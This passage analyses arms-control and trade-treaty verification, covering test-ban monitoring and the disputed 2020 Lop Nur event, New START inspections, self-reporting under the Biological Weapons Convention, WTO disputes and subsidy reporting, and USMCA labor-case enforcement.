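No inspection can take place yet, because the treaty takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, and nine ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A preparatory commission runs the network in the meantime. Its inspectors have practiced, most extensively in a 2014 field exercise, and the CTBTO scheduled the next one on that scale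 for Namibia in 2026. The milder procedures for asking a state to explain an event have received much less attention, according to the Open Nuclear Network (2024).

### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

The gap between the sensors and the inspections became a practical problem in February 2026. In the speech where he discussed New START, DiNanno also said that China had conducted a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, had prepared for tests with planned yields in the hundreds of tons, and had used decoupling to hide tests.

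The CTBTO (2026) replied the same day that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that later analysis had not changed this. China called the accusation groundless, and its ambassador in Vienna cited the reply as a rebuttal, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The reply supports China's denial less strongly than the ambassador suggested, because the CTBTO also gave the network's detection limit as 500 tonnes, and a smaller or muffled test could have gone undetected.

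On February 17 Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, about 450 miles away. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. The same day, the CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at the time of the alleged test. Both were far below the 500-tonne limit, and the data alone could not establish their cause. The positions it gave are about 60 km apart, which is some evidence against a single explosion, although such weak signals are hard to locate.

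Independent experts have not settled the matter. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found that compressional waves were strong compared with shear waves, as in an explosion. But according to Liang, NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the claim, because natural earthquakes can look the same when the evidence comes mainly from one good station. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* reports that satellite images of the site were also inconclusive. Kitov searched three days of the network's data and found 30 possible events across a wide region, but their timing suggests that most came from mining and other industry. DiNanno's claims about what China intended presumably draw on other intelligence, which Washington has not published.

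Inspectors on the ground in the summer of 2020 might have found aftershocks or radioactive gas. The United States could not have requested an inspection, because the treaty was not in force and neither the United States nor China had ratified it. The United States has instead worked on detecting such tests itself. On September 30, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve the detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the blast as an imitation of a decoupled test.

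### Mutual inspections and a shared network compared

| | New START | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 2 | 187 signatories |
| Main costs | Each state's own satellites, plus 18 short visits a year | A permanent network in 89 countries, paid for jointly |
| Who can start an inspection | Either state, without giving a reason | Any party, with evidence and 30 votes |
| Speed | Visits at short notice throughout the year | Sensor data within hours, a vote within 96 hours, inspectors some days later |
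| Secrets exposed | Warhead numbers and a view of the base | Very little through the sensors, potentially much during an inspection |

The visits under New START were cheap only because both countries already had expensive satellites. A smaller state could not have monitored the treaty this way. The test-ban network gives every member the same data, so Fiji can study a signal from China's test site at Lop Nur as closely as the United States can, if it has the experts. But because members share the cost, they can postpone repairs that no single government feels responsible for. The CTBTO had to maintain or support more than 130 stations in 2025 and warns that some equipment is past its useful life, yet its members froze the budget for 2026 and 2027.

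Distant sensors suit a ban on nuclear explosions unusually well, because the waves from a blast cross borders whether or not the tester cooperates and reveal little secret information beyond its time, place and size. A warhead on a missile gives off no such signal, so New START's inspectors had to visit the base. They could do so without anyone alleging a violation, so a visit didn't imply that the host was suspected of cheating. A test-ban inspection would begin with a public accusation and could bring foreign inspectors with drilling equipment to a nuclear test site for up to 130 days.

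### How governments choose the number of inspections

The quotas in missile treaties were political bargains too. The INF Treaty allowed 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15 and finally 10. START allowed 28, and New START's reduction to 18 became an issue when the US Senate considered the treaty. Supporters answered that one Type One inspection covered what had taken two visits under START, so ten Type One and eight Type Two inspections were equal to 28. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that inspectors had only 35 Russian sites to cover, compared with 70 across the former Soviet Union. It quotes Admiral Mike Mullen, then the top American military officer, as saying that there would be almost twice as many inspections per site. This is true only if each Type One inspection counts as two. Otherwise, the rate rose from 0.4 to about 0.5 inspections per site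 a year.

Either figure matters less than what the visits could detect. Suppose Russia had 400 deployed missiles and secretly put extra warheads on 40 of them. If all ten Type One inspections went to randomly chosen missiles, the chance of finding at least one violation within a year would be

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

After three years, the chance of detection would be about 96%. If Russia overloaded only four missiles, the chance in one year would fall to about 10%. But even with five extra warheads on each, four missiles would add only 20 warheads to the permitted 1,550, while 40 missiles would add 200. The quota protected poorly against minor cheating but much better against cheating large enough that it might affect the military balance.

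Governments find it harder to agree on which violations of a test ban are minor. According to a 2012 US National Academies report, summarized by Liang, tests below 100 tons could help a state check the safety of its weapons or develop simple low-yield ones, and tests between 100 and 1,000 tons could help it improve its warhead designs. A government that thinks an experienced nuclear power would gain little from such tests can accept a monitoring network with a 500-tonne detection limit and a voting rule that makes inspections hard to approve. One that fears even a few small tests will want more inspections, as the United States did in 1963, and must be ready to host them at its own test sites.

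## Biological weapons: a treaty that relies on self-reporting

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors or sensors. It took effect in 1975 and was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. Its 189 members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types and amounts that have no peaceful justification. As with chemical weapons, what is allowed depends on the purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb.

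When governments negotiated the treaty, an inspectorate seemed unattainable and not important enough to insist on. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory. President Richard Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers considered them unreliable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. The usual American standard requires verification to detect militarily significant violations, and few Western officials thought a secret biological arsenal would be militarily significant.

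### Consultations, complaints and annual reports

A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations, and since 1986 it has been able to call a meeting of all members. Cuba called one in 1997, after accusing the United States of dropping a crop pest from an aircraft, and Russia called one in 2022 over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Members did not agree on a finding at either meeting.

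A member can also complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate, and every member must then cooperate. But each of the five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself or an ally. Russia first used this procedure in October 2022, after its consultations failed. Its proposal for a commission of inquiry won two of 15 votes. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and ten members abstained. The UN secretary-general can separately send experts to investigate an alleged biological attack, but not a suspected weapons factory.

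In practice, each member has used its own resources to judge whether the others are complying, according to UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023). Countries without large intelligence services therefore have little information except what other governments tell them.

Since 1987 members have exchanged annual self-reports, called confidence-building measures. The forms cover laboratories and biodefense programs, disease outbreaks, scientific publications, laws, past weapons programs and vaccine plants. Members have agreed to file them, but the treaty does not require it, and no treaty organization checks the contents. The head of the small support unit in Geneva that collects the reports told members in August 2025 that they were not designed for assessing compliance (United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025)).

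### The Soviet program and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet Union, which had helped draft the treaty, violated it from the start. It expanded its weapons program in the early 1970s and hid much of it behind Biopreparat, an organization that officially made drugs and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the program.

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. This was possible, because livestock in the region did catch anthrax and people can get it from tainted meat. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the south of the city, and the United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, during the treaty's first review conference. Soviet officials again blamed the meat. In 1988 they sent doctors to the United States to present this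 account, and several American scientists found the doctors credible.

The evidence that could have settled the matter was in Sverdlovsk. The KGB had taken the hospital records, but two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes, which showed that victims had inhaled the bacteria. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the program. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in May 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran about 4 km downwind from the military site. Livestock had died along the same line up to 50 km away. The team published its map in 1994, 15 years after the leak.

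It found at least 66 deaths. *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, an American official's account from New Paradigms Forum, puts the toll above 100 and says that Moscow, under Vladimir Putin, again denies the program ever existed.

As with the later chemical attacks in Syria, the main suspect was the victims' own government. No other state had a right to visit the laboratory, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation by the Security Council. The Soviet Union began filing annual self-reports in 1987, but they did not disclose the program.

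*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) attributes this failure to the lack of verification and too much reliance on self-reporting. Inspectors would have made the program harder to run, but they might not have exposed it by themselves. In January 1991, British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites by special agreement. They saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine work, including a chamber for testing explosions, but their hosts denied everything. The visitors knew what to look for largely because Pasechnik had told them. Later visits covered more civilian sites in Russia, and in return Russian teams toured American ones, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The exchange broke down in the mid-1990s over access to Russian military laboratories.

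### Why the inspection protocol failed in 2001

In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol that would add inspections to the treaty. By 2001 the chairman's draft ran to more than 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities, and a new treaty organization would have visited a random selection of them and investigated suspected violations on site. On July 25, 2001, the Bush administration rejected the draft and said no amendment could make it acceptable. The talks stopped because they required consensus.

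Part of the explanation is that biotechnology is widespread in industry, and weapons work is hard to tell from civilian work. War on the Rocks gives the example of a fermenter, a steel tank that can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Nuclear inspectors can add up how much material a plant should hold, but the same calculation is nearly useless for organisms that multiply. A culture that doubles every hour grows about a thousandfold in ten hours, so a state could keep a few vials and produce a stockpile only when it wanted one. An inspector who finds a clean, empty fermenter learns little about what it made last month or will make next month. American officials argued that the protocol would catch few cheaters and might make them appear compliant.

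The governments also had political disagreements.

- Commercial secrets: In a chemical plant, software can hide most of what a sample contains. A sample from a biotechnology plant may include living cells of the strain that makes the product, and a competitor could grow more of them. American drug companies lobbied against random visits.
- Biodefense: Washington feared that visits would show an enemy which threats its defenses could not handle. Weeks after it rejected the draft, press reports revealed that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see how easily a terrorist could do the same. It had made only harmless bacteria, but the United States had not mentioned it in its annual reports.
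- Export controls: Western countries restrict sales of fermenters and dangerous microbes to states they distrust. Iran and other importing countries argued that this broke the treaty's promise of peaceful cooperation and wanted the protocol to limit such controls. The United States refused.

The technology alone cannot explain the outcome, because many governments, including European ones with large drug industries, were willing to accept the draft. One administration's choice does not fully explain it either, because the Obama administration also declined to revive the talks in December 2009. Ellen Tauscher, its under secretary of state for arms control, said that a binding protocol "would not achieve meaningful verification or greater security" (quoted in Tucker, *Seeking Biosecurity Without Verification*).

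The two explanations reinforce each other. If a short visit to a fermentation plant could reliably rule out weapons work, companies and defense laboratories would have had a stronger reason to accept the loss of secrecy. Because it could not, governments were considering inspections that would expose secrets but might not improve security.

### The strengthening talks in 2026

For 21 years, members did not seriously negotiate about verification. In 2022 they set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. The group will hold its final session from December 7 to 11, 2026, and report to a review conference in 2027.

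The draft report would set up another working group to develop compliance measures, possibly including legally binding ones, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), which describes an earlier version. It would also create an advisory body on science and a scheme for technical assistance, but not an inspectorate. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), by a long-time observer of the talks, reports that members had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the text by late August.

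That figure makes the talks look closer to success than they are, because members can abandon every agreed paragraph if they do not adopt the whole report. Some of the old disputes remain unresolved. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States questions the words "legally-binding" and that importing countries still want a way to challenge refused export licenses. Iran and Russia have objected to parts of the draft at recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process could implode if members reach no agreement in December.

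The United States had appeared to change course in September 2025, when President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust." In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged members to spend less time on the details of the proposal and use the political opening.

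The United States gave few details. The Trench reports that it submitted no working paper to the talks and instead held a lunchtime event in Geneva on December 15. The invitation, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), promised to explain what AI is and how it could help combat biological threats. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state, suggested using AI to fill in annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said AI might eventually support verification too but did not explain how, and his closing remarks on verification did not mention AI. Officials avoided a question about how members could know such a system worked.

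Some of these uses could help. Software that compares thousands of pages of reports with publications, patents and purchases might find a laboratory that a government did not report. But someone would still have to visit the laboratory, and the American proposal did not include a right to do so.

### Who files reports, and who reads them

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention filed 113 reports in 2024, more than ever before, and another 102 by mid-August 2025. The number of states that had never filed one fell from 62 in 2020 to 35. But about 65% of the 2025 reports were available only to other governments, and those governments make little use of them. At a 2024 workshop for national officials, only 7% of about 60 participants said they regularly read other countries' reports, while 59% said they hardly ever or never did.

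Other treaties that depend on self-reporting have had similar trouble. Only 13 of 57 parties to a treaty on pollution from ships filed a report in 1990, according to *International Agreements Are Not Well Monitored* (1992), a survey by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditors. Dai cites this figure as covering seven environmental treaties, but GAO gives it for that one alone. The table compares GAO's full results, which vary widely, with Dai's figures on human rights and two recent counts, including the one in EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global Biodiversity Framework* (2026).

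| Agreement | Period | Members that reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling | around 1990 | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| Nitrogen oxides (air pollution) | around 1990 | 16 of 17 | 94% |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | around 1990 | 52 of 65 | 80% |
| Tropical timber | around 1990 | 22 of 47 | 47% |
| Dumping waste at sea | around 1990 | 19 of 64 | 30% |
| Trade in endangered species | around 1990 | 25 of 104 | 24% |
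| Pollution from ships | around 1990 | 13 of 57 | 23% |
| Civil and political rights | 1992 | 59 of 113 up to date | 52% |
| Economic and social rights | 1992 | 46 of 116 up to date | 40% |
| Biological weapons | 2024 | 113 of about 189 | 60% |
| Biodiversity | 2026 | 125 of 196 | 64% |

Countries submitted 153 of the 360 reports (43%) required under the seven older environmental treaties. A submitted report could be nearly empty, and only 29 of the 52 ozone reports were complete.

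Many governments were unable to report, so a missing report does not necessarily mean a government was hiding something. The GAO heard of a developing country with one official and two consultants to inspect ships. The air-pollution treaty did well partly because most of its members were European states that already had measuring stations and staff. National officials who prepare the biological reports say they also lack enough staff, and that they have no legal power to demand information from other ministries.

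### When a self-report is informative

The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets standards for working conditions, received more than 80% of the reports due in every year of its existence except during the Second World War, according to figures Dai collected. Workers' and employers' representatives sit beside governments on the committee that reviews the reports. A labor ministry that claims to enforce a safety rule knows that a union may contradict it, and Dai argues that this prospect discourages false reports. The ILO's high filing rate may have other causes, such as its long experience and large staff. A filed report can still be wrong, but a union can point out the error.

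Outsiders can sometimes check a state's report without having a formal role in the review. Japan's first report to the UN Human Rights Committee, in 1980, was too vague to be of much use. Before the committee considered the second, in 1987, twelve Japanese groups obtained copies and published their own versions. They could do this because the public had access to the report, which is not true of most reports under the biological weapons treaty.

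Critics also need a specific claim to disprove. North Korea claimed to have separated plutonium only once, and inspectors could disprove that with a few samples. A form that requires only a general description of a government's biodefense program doesn't produce claims that specific. Even a standardized form works poorly if governments interpret its questions differently, as the support unit has found with the biological reports.

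Silence can be informative too, but only if honest members nearly always report. Suppose 5% of members are cheating, and half of the cheaters file nothing because they fear that someone will expose a false report. If a share q of the honest members also file nothing, the proportion of cheaters among the silent members is

0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × q)

If 40% of honest members fail to report, roughly the current level for biological weapons, about 6% of the members that don't report are dishonest, barely more than the 5% among all members. If only 5% of honest members failed to report, the share would be 34%, and a missing report would be a good reason to ask questions. Training officials to fill in the forms may therefore help detection more than it seems, because fewer honest members would fail to report.

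The calculation only works if false reports can be exposed and exposure has consequences. Otherwise, a cheater will file a report that looks like everybody else's. Money can supply part of the incentive to report. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, developing countries needed to report their use of ozone-depleting chemicals to show that they qualified for aid. Under the biological weapons treaty, a government currently loses little by filing late, leaving out a laboratory or sending nothing.

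## Trade agreements: complaints by injured firms and workers

Trade rules get closer attention than governments' biological weapons reports, which other governments can leave unread because a secret laboratory usually does them no noticeable harm. A firm that loses sales to an illegal import barrier wants to know why, and it often finds out before any official does.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has more than 160 members and administers agreements on tariffs, subsidies and other trade policies. The oldest is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, which the WTO took over in 1995. The WTO has no inspectors, and it rules on a suspected breach only when one member complains about another. Firms cannot file complaints, so an injured exporter has to persuade a government to file one.

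### From a banana company to a WTO ruling

In July 1993 the European Community, now the European Union, introduced common rules for banana imports that favored fruit from former European colonies in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific. The rules also reserved 30% of the licenses to import Latin American bananas for firms that had traditionally sold fruit from those colonies or from Europe. Chiquita, an American company that shipped bananas from Latin America, had to buy licenses from its rivals or sell less. Chiquita could see the harm in its own sales figures and trace it to a published regulation.

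- September 1994: Chiquita and an association of Hawaiian growers petitioned the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which runs American trade policy. USTR opened an investigation the next month.
- February 1996: After earlier talks had failed, the United States, Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras and Mexico jointly requested consultations, the compulsory first step in a WTO dispute.
- May 1996: The WTO set up a panel of three experts to hear the case.
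- May 1997: The panel ruled against the licensing system and other parts of the European rules. The WTO's Appellate Body upheld most of the ruling in September.
- April 1999: The European Union had changed its rules, but not enough. Arbitrators put American losses at $191.4 million a year, compared with the $520 million that the United States had claimed. Washington imposed 100% duties on that value of European goods, including handbags, bed linen and batteries.
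- April 2001: The two sides settled.

More than four and a half years passed between the petition and the retaliation. WTO remedies apply only to the future, so Chiquita received nothing for the sales it had already lost. It filed for bankruptcy in November 2001.

Latin American countries had already won two cases against European banana rules under the GATT, in 1993 and 1994. At that time, a ruling took effect only if every member, including the loser, accepted it, and the European side refused. Since 1995, rulings have taken effect unless every member, including the winner, rejects them.

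The European Union also argued that the United States had no right to bring the complaint because it exported hardly any bananas, but the Appellate Body disagreed. The US government was acting for Chiquita, an American company, rather than for American growers. Chiquita's chairman, Carl Lindner, was a large donor to both main parties, and it is hard to know whether a company with the same evidence but fewer connections would have received the same help.

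### Why many complaints never reach Geneva

Dai describes trade monitoring as a series of decisions, each of which can end a complaint. A firm first considers how badly a trade barrier hurts it, what it would cost to collect preliminary evidence, and whether it can influence its government and the outcome. The government then considers the firm's resources and access, and what it could gain from a formal dispute. Many more grievances start this way than become WTO cases.

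A rough calculation shows how quickly the odds fall. Suppose a petition costs a firm $300,000 to prepare, the government takes up one petition in five, and 60% of those cases end with the barrier gone. The firm's chance of success is 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. The petition is worth its cost only if removing the barrier would earn the firm at least

$300,000 / 0.12 = $2.5 million

An exporter that loses $100,000 a year will probably look for another market instead.

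Roughly half of the complaints filed with the WTO since 1995 never led to a panel report, often because the governments settled first. The cases that do get that far are a poor guide to how common violations are. Consumers who pay more because of a trade barrier rarely have a lobby like Chiquita's. Dai concludes that the process exposes politically important violations, which are not always the most harmful ones.

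### Petitions in Washington and Brussels

Chiquita used Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets any interested person ask USTR to act against a foreign trade practice. USTR has 45 days to decide whether to open an investigation. If it opens one and the petition alleges a breach of a trade agreement, USTR must seek consultations and then use the agreement's dispute procedure.

The European Union's Trade Barriers Regulation offers firms and industry associations a similar route. The European Commission normally decides within 45 days whether to investigate, and the investigation should take five to seven months. Since 2020 firms have also been able to report a barrier through a simpler online form. In both systems, officials make the final decision on whether to bring a WTO case.

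USTR can also open a Section 301 case without a petition. In March 2026 it opened cases against 16 economies over what it calls structural excess capacity, meaning production far beyond what markets demand. It received 1,070 comments and testimony from nearly 140 witnesses. On November 25 it proposed tariffs of up to 35% on 14 of the 16, according to The Rio Times' *US Holds Off on Mexico in New Tariff Plan* (2026). USTR found the practices unreasonable, a finding that American law allows even when no treaty has been breached. Such a case can therefore end in tariffs without any neutral body deciding whether the other country broke a rule.

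### Scheduled reviews that do not look for violations

The WTO also examines every member's trade policy on a schedule. It reviews the four largest traders every three years, the next 16 every five years and most others every seven. For each review, the member's government writes one report, the WTO's staff write another, and the other members ask questions.

Under the agreement that created them, these reviews are not a basis for enforcing obligations or settling disputes, although they resemble routine inspections. Dai notes that the staff depend mainly on the government's own account, and that the reviews do not try to judge whether particular measures follow the rules. In her assessment, the reviews had not produced accurate or complete information about compliance.

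Members can still learn from a review about a measure they had missed, and a government may be more forthcoming when it is not accused of breaking the rules. The arrangement also fits Dai's theory, because exporters already watch for barriers at their own expense, so governments have little reason to pay the WTO to do the same.

### Subsidies are harder to trace

Exporters are much less reliable monitors of subsidies. Suppose a manufacturer loses a contract in a third country to a foreign rival whose price is 15% lower. The rival may simply be more efficient, or it may have received free land, a tax break or a cheap loan from a state bank. The manufacturer knows it lost the contract but not whether any government broke a rule.

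The harm is also spread across many firms. A subsidy that costs 500 foreign competitors $200,000 each per year does $100 million of damage annually. But removing it would save each competitor only $1 million over five years, less than the $2.5 million that would justify a petition in the earlier example. An industry association could split the cost of a petition among its members if they agree to pay.

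The WTO therefore requires members to report their own subsidies, with a full notification due every two years. The chair of the subsidies committee, Jungsoo Hur, calls this the most fundamental transparency obligation under the subsidies agreement, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2025). Members often ignore this requirement. The table combines figures from Williams's *WTO Disappointed in Members Ignoring Requests to Report Their Subsidies* (2016) and World Trade Scanner's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026). The shares assume 164 members in 2016 and 166 in 2026.

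| Notification due | Counted in | Members that had not filed | Share that had filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | October 2016 | 63 | 62% |
| June 2015 | October 2016 | 89 | 46% |
| June 2021 | April 2026 | 80 | 52% |
| June 2023 | April 2026 | 78 | 53% |
| June 2025 | April 2026 | 100 | 40% |

Reporting seems to have worsened. About three years after each deadline, 62% of members had filed for 2013, but only 53% had filed for 2023. Compliance across all WTO notifications is higher, at 78.7% at the end of 2025, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Goods Council Debates Tariff Rules, Trade Concerns and Multilateral Trade Reforms*.

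A missing notification is weak evidence of a hidden subsidy. The United States has pointed out that governments would have nothing to report in many of the overdue notifications. Some governments also lack trained staff, and in 2026 the WTO invited officials from developing countries to Geneva to work through the requirements.

A member that thinks another has failed to report a subsidy can ask it to do so. If the other government does not respond promptly, the member can itself report the subsidy to the committee. The United States first did this in October 2011, listing about 200 Chinese programs and 50 Indian ones. Compiling such a list means searching foreign laws, budgets and company accounts, and few governments have the staff for that.

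Firms have a better option when subsidized goods arrive in their home market. They can ask their own government for a countervailing duty, an extra tariff that offsets the subsidy. Government officials then send detailed questions to the foreign government and the producer, and they can visit the producer's premises if the producer agrees and its government does not object. If the producer refuses, the officials may decide the case on the evidence they have, which often comes from the complainant. The producer can therefore lose its case by refusing, whereas the same refusal would stall an arms inspector. But a countervailing duty protects only the market that imposes it, so it does not help a manufacturer that lost a contract elsewhere.

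Even a public subsidy can be hard to challenge. The United States published what it paid its cotton growers, but when Brazil complained in 2002, Brazil still had to show that the payments had lowered the price other countries' growers received. An economist working for Brazil estimated that the world price would have been about 13% higher without the payments. In 2004 the panel agreed that some of the subsidies had significantly depressed prices.

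Subsidies are a useful test of Dai's theory because the WTO, its members and its dispute procedure are the same as for import barriers, but victims differ in how easily they can see the harm and its source. As the theory predicts, governments rely much less on firms' complaints alone. But if governments also wanted to protect the victims, Dai's table implies that the treaty organization would carry out inspections, and the WTO has no power to investigate subsidies on its own initiative.

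The likely reason is that governments dislike other countries' subsidies but want to keep their own. As in environmental treaties, where governments have similarly mixed feelings, private groups have partly filled the gap. Since 2009 Global Trade Alert, a research project based in Switzerland, has published its own records of subsidies and other measures that affect trade.

### Workers who complain to a foreign government

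The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since July 2020, also protects workers' right to form unions and bargain collectively. Its US-Mexico part includes the Rapid Response Labor Mechanism, under which a complaint from workers can lead to an investigation of a single factory.

For decades, many Mexican employers signed "protection contracts" with compliant unions that the workers had not chosen. *The Rapid Response Labor Mechanism of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement* (Bown and Claussen 2024) recounts that some scholars thought the Mexican government was complicit. Workers knew who was harming them, but their own government would not take up the case, which is the pattern Dai finds in human rights. The labor agreement that accompanied NAFTA, USMCA's predecessor, was little help. It provided only for cooperation and consultations on union rights, according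 to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026).

The new mechanism lets those workers appeal to the U.S. government instead. Dai acknowledges that a state may want to protect victims in another country, but says this usually serves some other interest. That interest is clear here, since the U.S. Department of Labor presents the mechanism as a way to stop unfairly low Mexican wages from hurting American workers and businesses. Mexico had also promised to reform its labor laws, so the complaints support changes its government has formally accepted.

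### How an investigation of a factory works

A case against MadoBox, which makes boxes for avocado exporters in the Mexican state of Michoacán, shows the first steps.

- Petition: Any person, group or government can petition the US government, which also has a confidential hotline and can start a case itself. A Mexican union filed the MadoBox petition on September 30, 2026. It complained of 11 dismissals and of a union that had entered the plant at the company's invitation.
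- First check: An American committee has 30 days to decide whether the evidence is credible enough to ask Mexico for a review. USTR made the request on November 2.
- Customs measure: USTR can suspend liquidation, the final calculation of import duties on the factory's goods. It did so at MadoBox on the day of the request. The goods can still enter the United States, but importers do not know how much duty they will eventually owe.
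- Mexico's review: Mexico has 10 days to agree to a review and 45 days from the request to finish it, in this case until December 17.
- Remedy: If Mexico finds a violation, the two governments can agree on a plan to correct it, such as a new union election or the reinstatement of dismissed workers. If they disagree, either can ask for a panel.

*Mexican Box Maker Blames Layoffs on Avocados* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that MadoBox denies the allegations and says it cut jobs because avocado exports had slumped. Weekly shipments to the United States did fall, from 28,000 tons to 11,000. The workers know they were dismissed, but establishing why will require accounts, dates and interviews.

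A panel has three labor experts. According to Mondaq, one comes from an American list, one from a Mexican list and one from a joint list of people who are citizens of neither country. The experts can visit the factory if Mexico agrees, and observers from both governments may accompany them. The House Ways and Means Committee's *USMCA Labor Enforcement Myth v Fact* (2019) says that the visits are not surprise inspections. The factory can turn the experts away, but the panel takes the refusal into account.

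After a first violation, the factory's goods can lose their tariff exemption and its owner can face fines. After a second, these penalties can extend to other factories of the same company. Repeat offenders can lose access to the American market altogether, and the U.S. Code lets USTR have customs officials refuse their goods.

Companies face pressure well before any penalty is imposed. One of the first cases, in 2021, concerned a General Motors pickup truck plant in Silao. The normal American tariff on these trucks is 25%, so if a plant like this shipped $100 million worth during a review, up to $25 million in duties would be in doubt. The Silao workers voted in a new union, which negotiated an 8.5% raise for the first year.

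### What about 50 labor cases have achieved

The United States brought two cases in 2021, four in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 13 in 2024, according to Opportimes' *The United States increases surveillance of labor reform in Mexico* (2025). Vanguardia's *Aumentan peticiones sindicales a EU por abusos laborales* (2026) reports another 20 between January 2025 and October 28, 2026, for a total of 51. MadoBox is the 52nd case. By comparison, no government has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention in 29 years.

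Most cases end without a panel. Six have gone to one, and the three panels that have finished ruled as follows.

| Workplace | Ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| San Martín mine | April 2024 | No jurisdiction |
| Atento Servicios call center | August 2025 | Denial of rights |
| Camino Rojo mine | March 2026 | Severe denial of rights |

Mexico won the first case (Kagan, 2024, *Mexico prevails in first USMCA RRM panel decision*). The Camino Rojo panel visited the site in December 2025, which shows that on-site checks are possible in practice. The other three cases have been awaiting a panel decision since December 2024, according to *Labor* (ICPA, 2026), a tracker kept by an association of trade compliance professionals.

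ICPA gives about 75 days as the typical time from petition to resolution, which is also the sum of the first two deadlines. Some cases take much longer. The one at the Akwel Juárez factory lasted from October 2024 to September 2026. At the tire maker Corporación de Occidente, Mexico concluded in January 2026 that nobody had violated the workers' rights. The two governments still agreed on a plan, announced in October, that gave twelve dismissed workers their jobs back or severance pay. So a government's review of a factory on its own territory does not always settle the case, even when no panel rules on it.

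By July 2025, USTR counted nearly 45,000 workers who had benefited from the mechanism and more than $6 million in back pay and benefits. But VU Manufacturing, an auto-parts maker on the Texas border, closed its plant in 2023 after two cases there. Benjamin Davis of the United Steelworkers says the mechanism has helped in some places but has not significantly changed conditions for the Mexican working class, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins*. Workers had approved 17,098 collective agreements by Mexico's labor reform deadline in May 2023, so about 50 cases reach only a small fraction of unionized workplaces.

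Monitoring by victims also cost money. Congress set aside $30 million over eight years for monitoring and another $180 million to support Mexico's labor reform. The Department of Labor posted five employees to Mexico and gave about $50 million to groups that inform workers and employers about the new system. Workers can easily notice that they never chose their union, but they may not know that this is illegal or whom to tell.

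The mechanism also applies unevenly across industries and countries. It covers manufacturing, services and mining but not agriculture, so workers who make avocado boxes can use it but avocado pickers cannot. Mexico can bring a case against an American workplace only if it is already under an enforced order from the US labor board, and Mexico has never brought one. According to Vanguardia, a Mexican union leader whose federation brought the MadoBox case said that his government considers the mechanism invasive but that it works for the unions.

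The three governments held USMCA's first joint review on July 1, 2026, and the United States refused to renew the agreement in its current form, according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026). The agreement remains in force. The governments will review it every year until they extend it or it expires on July 1, 2036, according to White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026). USTR has since opened several new labor cases. USTR head Jamieson Greer told senators in July that changes to the labor rules would probably need more work in 2027.

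### When a complaint brings no remedy

The United States and the European Union have filed more than a third of all WTO complaints. Bangladesh was the only least developed country to file one in the organization's first 25 years. It challenged Indian duties on its batteries in 2004, with help from a legal aid center in Geneva, and India dropped the duties within a year. The case suggests that poor countries file few complaints partly because they lack lawyers. Some also depend on the violator for aid or market access. Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali blamed American cotton subsidies for low prices, but none filed a complaint.

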